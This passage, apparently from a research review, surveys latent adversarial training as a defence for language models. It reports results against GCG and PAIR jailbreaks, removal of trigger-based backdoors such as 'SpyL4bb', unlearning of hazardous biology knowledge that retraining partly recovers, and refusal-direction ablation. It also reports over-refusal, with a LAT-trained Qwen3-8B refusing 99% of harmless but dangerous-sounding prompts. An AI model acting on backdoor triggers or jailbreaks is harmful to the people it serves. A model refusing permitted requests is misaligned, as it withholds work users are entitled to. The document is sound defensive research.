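The combination clearly helps, but the table doesn't isolate how much of the gain comes from LAT. On Llama 2, refusal training with only embedding perturbations cut PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0% and GCG's from 16.8% to 1.9%, so adding perturbations of the residual stream could lower these rates by at most a few more percentage points. Targeting did make a difference. When the search only pushed the model away from refusing, without pushing it towards a harmful answer, the trained model was much more vulnerable to GCG and to attacks that supply the start of its answer.

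Refusal training combined with LAT took far less computation than R2D2, a defence that trains on GCG suffixes. The combination needed nine times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, while R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many. R2D2 also used about 36 times as many GPU hours as the combination. It was still the best defence against GCG itself, with an attack success rate of 0.7% on Llama 2.

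The backdoor results are stronger evidence for LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that gave harmful answers whenever a prompt contained a secret trigger, such as "SpyL4bb". They used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the models to prefer harmless answers, without showing them the triggers. A reward model then scored the models' answers to prompts containing the trigger, giving safer answers higher scores. For "SpyL4bb", the score was −6.95 before training, −1.27 after DPO and 2.78 after DPO with LAT. For "ILoveAppleJuice", DPO barely raised the score, from −4.59 to −4.34, while DPO with LAT raised it to 0.00. They report a loss of less than one percentage point on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. This is true for most of the models, but one lost 2.3 points relative to DPO when training also used approximate versions of its trigger.

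They also applied LAT to unlearning, which means training a model to lose specific knowledge. On questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%, a model's score fell from 62.5% to 37.4% with a standard method and to 26.9% when they added LAT. After they retrained each version repeatedly on two examples of the unlearned material, the score rose to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it. Across their methods and subjects, this retraining recovered 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it. LAT made the knowledge harder to recover, but most of it was evidently still in the model.

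### How LAT changes refusal

In many chat models, refusal depends largely on one direction in the residual stream, and removing that direction makes the model comply with harmful requests. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova et al., 2025) examines how LAT affects this direction in Llama-2-7B-chat. They subtracted the activations of harmless requests from those of harmful ones and split the differences into components. The first two components explained about 74% of the variance after LAT, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% in a model trained with embedding perturbations.

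Abbas and colleagues expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions, making it harder to remove. They removed each model's own refusal direction at every layer and tested 520 harmful requests. The model trained on perturbed embeddings still refused 38.1% of them, compared with 20.4% for the original model and 16.9% for the LAT model. The first model's lead is clear, but the gap between the other two could be due to chance, so LAT didn't demonstrably make the model weaker than the original. However, a refusal direction from the LAT model was the most effective one for attacking all three models.

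This attack requires access to the model's internals, so it provides little evidence about attacks through prompts. But it shows that training against perturbations within a norm limit gives no general protection in activation space. Removing a whole component from every layer differs from the perturbations LAT trains on, and the change can be much larger.

A defence can also shift the activations while the model is running, without changing the weights. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi et al., 2026) compares the activations of a harmful request on its own with those of the same words inside a jailbreak. A sparse autoencoder splits both into components, a statistical test selects the ones that the jailbreak shifts consistently, and the defence shifts them back. On Llama-3.1-8B, the defence was about as safe as LAT and kept markedly more of the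 model's usefulness. On the other three models, LAT reached a higher level of safety.

The LAT models had about twice as much training data, so the comparison isn't quite even. The main practical difference is that a developer can adjust the strength of the autoencoder defence at any time, whereas LAT fixes the balance between safety and usefulness during training.

### What LAT costs in usefulness

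Sheshadri and colleagues reported small side effects. Llama 3's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones in style. Two papers from 2026 report much larger losses.

Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, tested a LAT version of the same Llama 3 model. They got the same 61.3% on MMLU, but found that accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, fell from 75.4% to 45.8%. The model trained on perturbed embeddings scored 67.7% on GSM8K. For Llama 2, they report that the LAT model complied with only 13% of harmless requests, compared with 78% for the original. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper, which reports 96.2% compliance and a score about three times as high on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. A difference in the model version or the prompts probably explains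 part of the discrepancy. The GSM8K result is more convincing because the MMLU scores agree.

Their own method, Latent Personality Alignment (LPA), applies LAT to 66 statements from personality questionnaires instead of harmful requests. The search pushes the model towards agreeing with a statement such as "I insult people", and training teaches it to disagree anyway. On Llama 3, Le and colleagues found these results:

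| | Original | LAT | Embedding perturbations (CAT) | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG success rate | 27% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR success rate | 25% | 2% | 26% | 3% |
| Direct harmful requests | 17% | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 75.4% | 45.8% | 67.7% | 73.7% |
| Training time | – | 45–90 minutes | 5–11 hours | 5–10 minutes |

Embedding perturbations gave no protection against PAIR here, although they worked well against it in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests. The two papers used different training procedures, so it is unclear whether the deeper layers accounted for the difference in results.

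Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) developed LPA further in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* and measured over-refusal with OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of 1,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Many models refuse a large share of these prompts. Qwen3-8B refused 53% before any extra training, 66% after LPA and 99% after LAT. They had stopped the LAT training as soon as ordinary benchmark scores began to fall, but by then the model was already refusing almost every prompt in this test.

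LPA's over-refusal rate is less certain. In the earlier paper, Le and colleagues reported nearly the same rate for LPA (97.3%) and LAT (99.6%). The later version used different statements and a different model, and either change could have affected the result.

### Making the training cheaper

He and colleagues tried to lower LAT's computing cost for text classifiers. Their method, LAT-ReFT, freezes the model and trains only a small correction to the activations h at one layer:

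h → h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

The rows of R define a 64-dimensional subspace, and W and b are learned. The formula replaces the part of h in this subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. A second change speeds up the inner search by running it on a copy of the model without the 25% of MLP neurons that matter least to the loss. The full model then trains against the perturbations found on the copy.

The correction has to cover more than the last token position, because attention carries the effects of the attack from uncorrected positions. When only the last position was corrected, GCG attacks still succeeded against a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model 61% of the time. Correcting the last 20 positions lowered this to 26%.

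The table gives GCG's success rates on film reviews when the attack adds ten tokens:

| Model | No defence | Training on GCG text (R2D2) | Embedding perturbations | LAT | LAT-ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 58% | 8% | 2% | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99% | 35% | 35% | 10% | 26% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 19% | 19% | 14% | 33% |

LAT-ReFT used 29.6% less computation per step than LAT on average and trained at most 0.02% as many parameters as the model contains. It also cut peak memory by more than half, which may matter more to someone with a single GPU. However, it was clearly less robust on all three models. The attack was fairly weak, with only ten rounds of search, so a determined attacker would probably do better against every defence in the table.

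### Which failures count as near

LAT trains only against failures within ε of a training example, and that set depends on the layer, the norm and the coordinates. The papers mostly chose all three by trial and error:

| Work | Model | Layers perturbed | Norm limit ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | 4 | Several values compared |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, jailbreaks | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B | 8, 16, 24 and 30 | Chosen by a sweep |
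| Sheshadri and colleagues, backdoors | Five models with backdoors | 4, 12, 20 and 28 | Chosen by a sweep |
| Merzouk and colleagues, LPA | Qwen3-8B | Embeddings, 8, 16, 24 and 30 | 6 |
| He and colleagues, LAT | Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 1.0 |
| He and colleagues, LAT | Qwen-2.5-3B | 8 | 1.5 |
| He and colleagues, LAT | Pythia-1.4B | 4 | 0.5 |
| He and colleagues, LAT-ReFT | Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 0.5 |
| He and colleagues, LAT-ReFT | Qwen-2.5-3B | 18 | 0.5 |
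| He and colleagues, LAT-ReFT | Pythia-1.4B | 4 | 0.2 |

As with embedding radii, limits for different models or layers are not directly comparable. Casper and colleagues say the perturbation size is hard to interpret or choose in a principled way.

The choice of layer determines which later computations can turn a small change into a failure. When Merzouk and colleagues perturbed a single layer at a time, layers 8 to 16 worked best, and perturbing only the embeddings or the last layers was much less effective. They also found that larger limits on perturbation size always lowered the attack success rate, but with little further gain beyond ε = 1. If the limit is too small, perturbations may never leave the plateau around an activation, which would leave little to train against.

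The choice of coordinates matters here, as it did for embeddings. If activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another, a perturbation of length 1 under the usual norm is a tenth of a standard deviation in the first direction but ten standard deviations in the second. Whitening, which QLD uses, would correct this and bring LAT's inner search closer to a search for a design point.

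The two attempts to do something like this were inconclusive. Casper and colleagues rescaled the distance for each neuron and saw no clear difference. Sheshadri and colleagues whitened the perturbations when training a model to forget the Harry Potter books. The model forgot less than with ordinary LAT, but the trade-off with its general abilities was also smaller. They also changed how they updated the weights, so whitening may not have caused these differences.

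### Training on activations that no text produces

Nearly every perturbation that LAT finds creates an activation that no text can produce. Casper and colleagues regard this as an advantage because developers can't search every possible text, and training on a larger set of activations may cover failures that their text searches have missed. One objection is that the model uses capacity on activations that will never occur, and that it may learn to refuse too readily because refusing is the safe response to strange activations.

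The argument for coverage is incomplete because the perturbations within ε do not include every activation that an attack could produce, and the search does not always find the worst perturbation. In a model that reads from left to right, a suffix adds new positions after the original prompt and leaves the prompt's activations unchanged, so no perturbation of the original positions is equivalent to adding a suffix. A rewritten prompt changes nearly all the activations at once, probably by more than ε. Whether LAT protects against real text therefore has to be tested empirically.

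On film reviews, LAT resisted GCG better than R2D2 did on all three models, and for Llama-3.1-8B it used less than a twentieth of the computation per step. The protection also extends to attacks that don't resemble the training examples. Merzouk and colleagues applied LPA to Mistral-7B, which has had little safety training, without changing any settings. The success rate fell from 78% to 3% for GCG, from 73% to 25% for PAIR, and from 79% to 33% for direct harmful requests. Most of the attacks that still succeeded were plain or persuasive requests, which need no unusual tokens.

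Transfer failed badly when He and colleagues trained Pythia to check whether two passwords match. The prompts are 12 to 20 tokens long, so GCG's ten-token suffix is a large addition. GCG succeeded 92% of the time with no defence and 88% after LAT. Training on GCG text cut this to 4%. It also did better than LAT on spam detection, where GCG succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% after LAT. When an attack changes much of the input, small perturbations around the original activations seem to be a poor substitute for examples of the attack.

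*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) combines continuous perturbations with discrete attacks on the text during training. The discrete attacks are always inputs that real text can produce, and the continuous perturbations take little enough compute to use at every step.

The backdoor experiments are the best evidence that LAT covers failures no text search has found. A text search is unlikely to find the trigger "SpyL4bb", yet LAT largely removed its effect without training on it. However, these backdoors led to harmful answers, which LAT was already targeting. In the experiments of Casper and colleagues, the backdoors produced meaningless strings that LAT was not targeting, and LAT sometimes made those backdoors stronger. LAT may therefore be much more reliable at finding unknown causes of a known kind of failure than at finding unknown kinds of failure.

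The evidence on loss of general ability is less favourable to LAT, but it doesn't clearly show that the unreachable activations are to blame. LPA also trains on them, at the same depths as the jailbreak experiments and with a generous perturbation limit of 6, and it kept nearly all of the models' benchmark scores. Merzouk and colleagues also trained models on the personality statements with reversed or shuffled answers. These models could also become resistant to attack, but only by losing much more general ability. The perturbation limits were the same each time, so most of the loss must have come from the answers the models were trained to give.

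Over-refusal could have a similar explanation. The LAT model in their comparison learned from 4,947 harmful requests, all paired with refusals, and a model trained on so many refusals may start refusing any request that sounds similar. Training a model on the same refusals without perturbations would show how much LAT adds to over-refusal. Until someone runs that comparison on prompts like those in OR-Bench, the 99% refusal rate is only weak evidence against training on unreachable activations, though it is a good reason to test a LAT model carefully before using it.
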